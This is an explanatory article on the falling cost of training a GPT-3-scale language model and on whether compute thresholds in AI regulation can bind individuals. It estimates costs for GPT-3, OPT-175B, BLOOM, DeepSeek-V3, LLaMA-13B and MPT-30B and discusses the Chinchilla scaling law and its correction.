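# The falling cost of training a GPT-3-scale language model, and whether compute thresholds can bind individuals

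## What GPT-3 is and how the price of a training run is worked out

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI introduced it in May 2020, and an outside estimate the following month was that the computing for one training run cost about $4.6 million. By 2026 small teams were spending under $10,000 to train models with scores similar to GPT-3's on some tests.

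The fall in price matters to lawmakers because some laws and proposals regulate AI models according to how much arithmetic was used to train them. A compute threshold is an amount of training arithmetic above which a legal duty applies. That duty may be licensing, which requires the developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, or registration, which requires only that the developer tell the authorities. A threshold separates companies from private individuals only while the arithmetic is expensive, so it matters how people calculate the price of a training run and what they include in it.

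### The model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter to process every word. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token and not to follow instructions. To get French translations, a user typed some English sentences with their French versions, added a new English sentence and let the model continue the pattern. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot use and typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples. In this few-shot setting, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It scored 79.3% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose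 the sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, compared with 95.6% for people.

OpenAI trained eight models of this design, the smallest with 125 million parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The name GPT-3 without a size normally means the largest. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Training went over the Wikipedia text more than three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. OpenAI trained the models on Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) in a cluster that Microsoft provided. It did not publish how many chips it used or how much the training cost.

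The paper does suggest that the bill was large. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in the tests, but a bug in the filter let some through. They noticed only after the model was finished, and wrote that the cost of training ruled out doing it again.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The paper gives the amount of arithmetic used in training, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a whole run is the model's training compute. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a measure of speed. The figure comes from a rule of thumb that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had set out a few months earlier.

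A model like GPT-3 consists mostly of large tables of parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations count as 2 FLOP per parameter. This forward pass produces a prediction of the next token.

Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. For every table, the computer has to calculate how the error varies with the parameters in the table. It also has to calculate how the error varies with the values that came into the table, because the layer before needs that result to make its own corrections. Each of the two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter. The sum is 6, and since the whole procedure repeats for every token of training text:

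**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

For GPT-3, with an exact parameter count of 174.6 billion, 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion comes to 3.14 × 10²³.

The rule ignores some of the work, chiefly the part of the attention step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. That work grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues calculate it per token as twice the number of layers, times the length of the text window, times the width of the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a window of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, which gives 4.8 billion operations per token in the forward pass, compared with 349 billion from the parameters. The omission is therefore under 1.5%. It is also small in at least some recent work. For the new language model described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the attention operations that the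 same rule leaves out are about 2% of the total.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters.

The rule also lets outsiders calculate a model's training compute from its parameter and token counts, which many developers publish. Chips get faster and rental prices fall, but the rule will always give about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

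### From operations to dollars

Calculating the cost of a training run from its number of operations requires three more numbers: a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the hourly price of renting the chip.

Chip makers advertise a peak speed that no training run sustains, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, defines utilization as the model's observed operations per second divided by the combined peak speed of all the chips. In the Beam project, on Nvidia B300 chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, utilization reached 21% while training ran steadily. The average over all steps was 18%, because each restart brought a slow warm-up. Utilization fell to 13.7% during a later stage of training on longer texts. The developers of BLOOM, an open model about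 the size of GPT-3, reported 48% on Nvidia's older A100 chips.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, use the standard formula:

**cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

Dividing the compute by the speed a chip actually achieves gives the number of chip-seconds, and dividing that by 3,600 gives the number of GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. For Chinese models of 2024 and 2025, Denain and Wu assume that utilization in the main stage of training was between 15% and 35% and that a GPU-hour cost between $1.50 and $3.00. Those two ranges alone make the highest cost estimate for a model nearly five times the lowest, so a training cost given to three significant figures is usually more precise than its inputs justify.

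The best-known estimate from this arithmetic is $4.6 million, which Chuan Li published in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* on 3 June 2020, on the blog of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li divided the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP from OpenAI's paper by a speed of 28 trillion FLOP/s for one V100, which gives 11.2 billion seconds, or about 355 years on a single chip. At Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour, 355 years comes to $4.66 million, which Li gave as $4.6 million.

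This version of the formula has no separate utilization term because Li built utilization into the speed. A V100 has special circuits, called tensor cores, that raise its theoretical peak to 112 trillion FLOP/s. Li doubted that real training would get near that peak, because the speed-ups he had seen from these circuits were just under twofold for image models and up to fourfold for some language models. The estimate therefore used 28 trillion FLOP/s, twice the chip's ordinary speed of 14 trillion. That is 25% of the tensor-core peak, a utilization well within the range of the later figures. If OpenAI's engineers got the fourfold speed-up, the same run cost $2.3 million.

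The estimate is the price of renting hardware for one successful run at a plausible speed, on terms that Lambda offered its customers. OpenAI may have paid Microsoft quite a different amount. Li's "355 years" only expresses the amount of computation, since no single chip could have trained the model. The parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest GPU memory Li could cite was 48 gigabytes. A thousand V100s would have needed a little over four months, and the estimate has no separate allowance for linking them together. It also leaves out salaries, preparing the text, experiments, failed attempts and the seven smaller models.

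As the estimate was repeated, it came to be stated more firmly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) wrote in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a paper on how falling costs spread AI abilities to more people, that GPT-3 cost "at least $4.6 million in cloud compute". That is probably fair for the whole project, but "at least" is too strong for the training run alone, because a faster run would have cost less.

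### Renting, owning and paying for the whole project

Li priced GPT-3 as if the chips were rented. A company that owns its chips has different costs, and so does one that must pay for everything leading up to the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, gives the most careful comparison, pricing several dozen large models by more than one method.

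Their rental method, like Li's, multiplies GPU-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price. By default they use the rate for a three-year commitment, even for a run that lasted weeks, because the quotes they had requested from providers were well below the public list prices.

The ownership method starts with the purchase price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues take the price of a chip and scale it up to cover the rest of the server, then add 23% for the network that joins the servers. (Networking makes up about 19% of the cost of a whole cluster, and 1 ÷ 0.81 is about 1.23.) Hardware keeps some value after a run, so they count only the value lost during the run. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones arrive. They then add the cost of electricity, which averages 9% of the total. The result is called amortized hardware plus energy cost.

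For example, Cottier and colleagues list a 2018 price of $11,458 for one V100 chip. The rest of the server and the network bring the cost to roughly $23,800 per chip. This hardware loses about $6,700 in value in its first year, or 76 cents an hour if the chip runs around the clock, compared with the $1.50 an hour Li used.

A gap of that size is typical. Rental prices were about twice the ownership costs on average across the models in the study, though the gap can be wider for individual models. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published rental-based estimates for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which can be compared with the ownership figures from Cottier and colleagues. The developers' records for BLOOM and OPT-175B, two open models of about GPT-3's size, provide a rough check.

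| Model | Rented GPU-hours | Amortized hardware plus energy | Developers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $78 million | $40 million | – |
| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | $30 million | – |
| BLOOM | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | about $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.5 million | $0.7 million | $1.98 million |

The two methods differ most for Gemini because Google designs its own chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each chip costs Google about $5,000, while the rental method uses the price Google charges outside customers. Checking the estimates against recorded costs does not settle which method is better. The rental estimate was closer for OPT-175B, whose developers at Meta logged 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour. The ownership estimate was closer for BLOOM, but BLOOM's recorded cost is itself inferred from a grant of about €3 million that paid for the whole project and the final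 run's 37% share of the project's energy use. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the ownership method could be too high or too low by a factor of three or four for a model trained on GPUs, mostly because outsiders rarely know the number of GPU-hours.

Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method for the largest developers, and they are surely right for those companies. But a private person with a few thousand dollars cannot buy a cluster and spread its cost over years of other work, so that person will pay the rental price. Renting also avoids the upfront purchase of hardware, which the ownership figures obscure by charging each run only a share of the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount they attribute to the training run.

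Both methods cover only the final run. To estimate the cost of a whole project, Cottier and colleagues multiply the final run's compute to allow for experiments, failed attempts and testing, then add staff costs. They put the multiplier between 1.2 and 4, with a middle value of 2.2. The evidence for the multiplier is thin but consistently puts it above 1. GPT-3's seven smaller versions add 14% to the compute of the main run, not counting any failed runs. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their compute on smaller models, and the OPT-175B team estimated its total cost at roughly double that of the largest run.

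Staff costs, including shares in the company, made up between 29% and 49% of the total for the four projects the study costed in this way: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. These figures involve a good deal of guesswork. For every project except Gemini, the study assumed that a typical listed contributor gave a fifth of their working time. It used one pay scale for all four, with a middle value of $330,000 a year, and warns that this may fit OpenAI's early years badly. It put the hardware cost of GPT-3 over the whole development at $4 million. Hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the total across the four projects, which would put the total for GPT-3 at roughly $6 million to $8.5 million. The $4 million is close to Li's number by coincidence, since it covers more computing at a lower hourly cost.

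The final run makes up an even smaller share of a company's research budget than of the spending on a single model. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with research budgets at three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and the final runs of the models it released took 9.6% of that. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The rest went to experiments, generating training text, and models that were never released.

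Someone copying an old model can avoid some of that spending, because much of it bought knowledge of what works, and some of that knowledge is now in published papers. Denain and Wu look for this effect in their data, expecting companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai does not, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from three companies. The argument is easier to make for GPT-3, whose design has been public since 2020.

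### The $5.6 million that was not DeepSeek's budget

In January 2025, many people mistook the price of DeepSeek-V3's final training run for the price of the whole project. The model, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had scores close to those of the leading American systems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Headlines described the model as a $6 million rival to models on which American companies had spent far more.

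Two checks support the number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3. The model is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the compute of GPT-3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a similar calculation to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about a tenth of what DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. Epoch AI checked the main stage of training using the cluster's speed. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, to process a trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.66 million GPU-hours and cost $5.3 million.

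The reported hours also allow an estimate of utilization, though the result depends on which peak speed is used. Spreading 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, which is 35% of the H800's peak for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Denain and Wu use the 8-bit peak and put the same run's utilization at 23%.

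The $5.6 million figure is sound but narrow, since the technical report excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design and data. The $2 rental rate was also hypothetical, because DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared citing the $5.6 million to quoting one line of a parts list as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and that its servers represented an investment of about $1.6 billion.

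Those larger sums overstate the cost of DeepSeek-V3. By the newsletter's own account, DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, and the two also used them for trading, research and serving customers. The project's cost lay somewhere between the two figures, and only DeepSeek knows where. The criticised $5.6 million is still the right figure to compare with GPT-3's $4.6 million, because both are the cost of renting chips for a final training run. DeepSeek-V3's final run, four years later, cost a fifth more and used ten times the arithmetic.

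### What counts as a GPT-3-scale model

"GPT-3-scale" can mean three things, and the price also depends on which one the buyer wants. A person who could afford one might be far from affording another.

A **full-size copy** has about GPT-3's parameter count and training compute. Whether it is any good does not enter into the definition.

An **equal-loss model** is a model of any size that predicts text about as well as GPT-3. Loss is the standard measure of prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a stretch of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly but very slowly with compute, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the compute therefore raises the loss by only 3.5%, and cutting it to a tenth raises the loss by 12%, so two models can have nearly equal losses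 even if one took several times as much compute to train. Loss also depends on the choice of text and how the software splits it into tokens, so a claim of equal loss means little unless both models are tested on the same text, split the same way.

An **equal-score model** is a model of any size that matches GPT-3 on a chosen set of tests. Most claims of a cheap GPT-3 are about equal-score models, and this standard is the easiest to meet because whoever makes the claim chooses the tests. Some much smaller models met it in 2020. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, used about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. It scored 34.5% on Natural Questions, a test built from real search queries, after extra training on similar questions, while GPT-3 scored 29.9% with only examples in its prompt. On TriviaQA, however, T5-11B scored 50.1% and GPT-3 scored 71.2%. Brown and colleagues found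 that TriviaQA scores rose steadily with model size and suggested that larger models hold more facts, so a small model that matches GPT-3 at finishing stories may still know much less.

GPT-3's score also depends on how many examples it is given. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, so the developer of a rival model could truthfully claim to match GPT-3 at any of these three scores. A fair comparison is between two base models, given the same number of examples, on tests that include factual knowledge.

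The difference between these meanings matters most when a law counts FLOP. Pilz and colleagues attribute the fall in training costs to cheaper hardware, which buys more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same performance. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of all three kinds of model, but it doesn't change whether a full-size copy crosses a compute threshold, because the copy takes 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in any year. If a threshold lies below that figure, the copy stays subject to the law even when a hobbyist can afford it. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, so an equal-loss or equal-score model can fall below a threshold that GPT-3 would have crossed.

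## 2020 to 2023: full-size copies, then smaller models trained on more text

For about two years after GPT-3, developers who wanted to match it trained models at least as large. Two groups released full-size copies in 2022, and each spent more than $1 million on computing for the final training run. In March of that year, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, showed that GPT-3 had far too many parameters for the amount of text OpenAI had trained it on. Developers could then match GPT-3 more cheaply by training a smaller model on more text.

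### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta tried to reproduce GPT-3 as closely as it could, and released the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-3, trained with most of the same settings.

Meta's team trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, which have almost three times the peak speed of the V100s used for GPT-3. In *LLaMA*, a paper on a later Meta model, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) put the run at 34 days on all 992 chips, or 809,472 GPU-hours. Lambda's estimate for GPT-3 amounts to about 3.1 million V100-hours. At the hourly rate in Meta's logs, OPT-175B's final run cost $1.98 million.

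Hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run manually at least 35 times over two months. Each time, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, from which they inferred another 70 or more automatic restarts. When the loss shot up instead of falling, they usually went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a lower learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Each chip sustained up to 147 trillion FLOP/s, or 47% of its peak. If the run covered the 300 billion tokens in its schedule, the average over the 34 days was closer to 35%.

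The paper has 19 authors. Ben Cottier, who later led Epoch AI's study of training costs, counted 11 people on the core team and put the project's length at 78 days.

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers led by the AI company Hugging Face. The model's fact sheet, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the French government and Hugging Face among the funders and dates the project from May 2021 to May 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, but its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, while GPT-3's was mostly English.

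BLOOM's final training run took about three and a half months on 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer and used 1.08 million GPU-hours (*BLOOM*, 2022). It cost an estimated $1.2 million and went more smoothly than Meta's. One or two GPUs failed each week, but the team kept four spare servers ready and saved the model every three hours, so it lost little time. A software bug and full disks caused the worst interruptions, which lasted five to ten hours. The training loss spiked once and recovered.

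The final run went smoothly partly because the BigScience team had learned from earlier failures. The team had tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, but training failed and could not be recovered. They suspected the 16-bit number format, which cannot hold very large values. The A100 supports another 16-bit format with a much wider range, and the final run used it without trouble.

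Neither OPT-175B nor BLOOM quite equalled GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 tasks from the GPT-3 paper. With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and its results on the other three were too erratic to interpret. It fell further behind when the prompt included examples. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B and BLOOM each scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on average.

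Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for it. BLOOM was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, so from July 2022 a person who wanted a model of GPT-3's size no longer had to pay to train one. Cottier calculated that a user could then run BLOOM on eight rented A100s for about $240 a day.

### What a volunteer group could do

EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, formed in 2020 to replicate GPT-3. Its largest model in this period had 20 billion parameters. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team trained it on 96 A100s, which the cloud company CoreWeave provided. Training ran for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, a little under a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. At the reported speed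 of 117 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the training would take 58 days without interruption and use about 135,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $270,000.

The group could not afford to test different training settings at full size, so it chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had used for its models of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Black and colleagues thought the resulting settings were almost certainly not the best ones. They also found a coding mistake in the model's design when training was too far along to start again, though small experiments later suggested it did no harm. The group also could not afford a full set of tests on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service.

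GPT-NeoX-20B's developers reported that it beat the GPT-3 models at arithmetic, probably because its training text contained many equations. It did not match GPT-3 overall. Touvron and colleagues list it at 33.6% and GPT-3 at 43.9% on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%.

One of the main developers told Cottier that a lack of chips had held the group back more than a lack of skill. Two people did most of the work. A few volunteers could therefore run a training job of this size in early 2022, but only because a company let them use hardware that would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to rent.

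### Cottier's estimates of what a copy required

In late 2022 Cottier drew on these projects to estimate what it had taken to build GPT-3 and what it took to copy it.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

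The figures in the GPT-3 column are probably too high. Cottier gave a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million for all of GPT-3's computing, while the later study he led put the hardware cost of the whole development at $4 million. That study priced chips as owned rather than rented, but this usually makes only a twofold difference, which is too small to explain a twelvefold gap. The OPT-175B figures have better support because Meta published its logs, but Meta's rule of thumb that the whole project cost about twice the final run gives a total closer to $4 million than $6 million.

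Cottier also asked how much money a less expert team would need. He started from the price of the arithmetic alone. At Google's on-demand price for A100s, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $0.8 million if the chips ran at their full advertised speed. Three adjustments turn this into a budget:

- **Utilization.** A leading laboratory might reach 50% of peak speed and a new team 30%.
- **Experiments and failures.** The final run might use half of a leading laboratory's computing but only a fifth of a new team's.
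- **Price of hardware.** Cottier assumed that owning chips costs 30% of the on-demand rental price, and that a team renting for a year pays 63% of it.

With these values, the leading laboratory pays about $1 million and the new team about $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier rounded these figures up to allow some margin, to $2 million for a laboratory such as OpenAI or DeepMind and $10 million for four people with two years of full-time experience between them. He was 70% confident that this was roughly right.

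The record to that point fitted the estimate. Cottier found 13 models comparable to GPT-3 in design and compute by September 2022. All came from companies with more than $10 million in capital or partnerships that included such a company. He found no case of a university, a very small company or an independent group producing one alone.

### The Chinchilla result

BLOOM's developers planned to train it on the 341 billion tokens of text they had prepared. During training, they concluded from a new paper that large models needed more text, so they added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of the data.

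The paper was by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a large model and little text or on a smaller model and more text, because compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The DeepMind team wanted to know which split gives the lowest loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

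**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their data.

- **E** is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below this level.
- **A / N^α** is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
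- **B / D^β** is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the text grows.

With compute fixed, a model with more parameters has to be trained on fewer tokens. The best split is the point at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when α × A / N^α equals β × B / D^β. The two exponents turned out to be similar, so at the best split the two kinds of extra loss are about equal, and a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of tokens.

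This gives the rule of thumb that a model should have about 20 training tokens for every parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates which constants produce that ratio. If both exponents are 0.35, the best ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A. The number has no deeper basis, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as a calibration from actual training runs.

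OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens. With the same compute, OpenAI could instead have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

OpenAI's choice followed the best advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with this result to the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the model during training. Developers normally lower it gradually so that the last corrections are small and precise. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and judged shorter runs by losses measured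 partway through, before the small corrections. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have been on a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters.

DeepMind then tested its conclusion on a large model. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of other tests.

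### The correction

The formula's published constants were wrong, which affects estimates of how cheaply a developer could match GPT-3. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data from one of DeepMind's charts, where each dot's position gave a model's size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and got different constants.

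The original team had used three methods to find the best split. Two compared training runs more directly and pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The third was the formula, whose constants implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the results differed because DeepMind had rounded the published constants too heavily and its curve-fitting program had stopped too early. One of the lead authors at DeepMind confirmed the second mistake. The margins of error had also looked too narrow, because they would have required some 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

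The corrected formula is:

**loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / D^0.3658**

The formula agrees with the other two methods on a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the rule of thumb still holds. For GPT-3, it estimates that limited model size added 0.059 to the loss and limited training text added 0.132, more than twice as much.

### "GPT-3 quality" for $450,000

MosaicML, a company that sold training software and computing, turned the Chinchilla result into a price in September 2022. Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, an article on the company's blog, proposed a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens, close to the 20-to-1 rule. Its compute is

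6 × 30 billion × 610 billion = 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a third of GPT-3's. They put the cost on MosaicML's own service at about $450,000.

The price is plausible for a final run. MosaicML charged $2 an hour for an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory the following spring. At that rate, $450,000 buys 225,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to finish the run at 43% utilization. The company said it regularly got more than 40%. On the 256-chip cluster it used for its measurements, the run would take about five weeks.

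MosaicML also polled Twitter and LinkedIn users about the cost of training a model of GPT-3's quality. About 60% of those who answered thought it would cost more than $1 million, and 80% thought more than $500,000. A social media poll is weak evidence of expert opinion, but these answers were reasonable because OPT-175B's final run had cost nearly $2 million only months before.

MosaicML used "quality" to mean the loss that DeepMind's formula predicted. The company said it had not yet trained the model. It reported predicted losses of 2.078 for GPT-3 and 2.071 for its own design. The constants printed in DeepMind's paper instead give 2.002 for GPT-3 and 2.007 for MosaicML's design, which makes GPT-3 very slightly better.

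Cottier calculated a similar reduction in compute that year. He found that the model needing the least compute to match GPT-3's predicted loss would have about 15 billion parameters and be trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, again a third of GPT-3's total. He priced the final run at $290,000 for a developer with its own hardware and $960,000 for one renting at full cloud prices.

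The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both relied on the faulty formula. Cottier used it to calculate the optimal ratio and got 78 tokens per parameter, close to the mistaken ratio of 70. MosaicML used it to predict the loss but took its ratio from the rule of thumb.

The corrected formula gives a smaller saving. It predicts a loss of 2.009 for GPT-3 and 2.029 for MosaicML's design. The model that would match GPT-3 with the least compute has about 41 billion parameters, is trained on 777 billion tokens, and takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 took 1.6 times that much compute, not three times. At MosaicML's cost per operation, the price rises from $450,000 to about $780,000.

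| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss predicted by corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.009 |
| MosaicML's design | 30 billion | 610 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.029 |
| Cottier's design | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 2.037 |
| Cheapest match to GPT-3 | 41 billion | 777 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.009 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 2.049 |
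| MPT-30B | 30 billion | 1.05 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.010 |

The last two rows are models that developers actually trained, so their test scores provide a check on the predictions.

### LLaMA-13B

Meta introduced the LLaMA models in February 2023. LLaMA-13B had 13 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, or 77 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues deliberately went well past the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the model that was cheapest to train, but a company that serves many users also pays each time the model runs, and a small model costs less to run. LLaMA-13B could run on a single GPU.

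Its training took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's, and 135,168 GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, MosaicML's price in 2023 for the same type of chip, that is about $340,000. It beat GPT-3 on most of the tests for which Touvron and colleagues list both:

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 78.9 | 79.2 |
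| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC, challenge | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| RACE, middle school (reading comprehension) | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| RACE, high school | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| MMLU, 5 examples | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | **81.0** | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | **57.6** | 56.4 |

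The prompts contained no examples unless the table gives a number. Several of the margins are small, and the GPT-3 scores come from earlier papers rather than new tests under identical conditions. Still, LLaMA-13B is a good example of a model that matches GPT-3's scores with a quarter of the training compute.

The $340,000 figure excludes most of what Meta spent. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the LLaMA family used 2,048 A100s for about five months. By their energy figures, the final runs of all four models made up less than a third of that work.

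### MPT-30B

MosaicML released its own model in June 2023, shortly before the software company Databricks bought MosaicML. Databricks' announcement, *MPT-30B*, describes a model with 30 billion parameters, as in the earlier plan, but trained on 1.05 trillion tokens instead of 610 billion. Training took 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP, which the company described as 60% of GPT-3's compute, with 17% of the parameters. MPT-30B beat GPT-3 on six of nine tests with no examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 scores again came from the original paper.

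MPT-30B confirms that a much smaller model can match GPT-3, but not that training one costs $450,000. It used 1.7 times the compute of the 2022 design, almost exactly what the corrected formula requires for GPT-3's predicted loss. MosaicML trained it mostly on A100s at an average utilization of just over 46%, and by then charged $2.50 an hour for the 40-gigabyte version. At that utilization and price, the whole run would cost about $900,000, twice the advertised figure.

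MosaicML had a commercial reason to make training look cheap and easy. Both announcements invited readers to sign up for a demonstration of its service, and the 2022 article presented its estimate as busting a myth. But the company offered to do business at these prices, which makes them better evidence than a calculation with no seller behind it. The prices did not cover the customer's staff, text preparation, or experiments.

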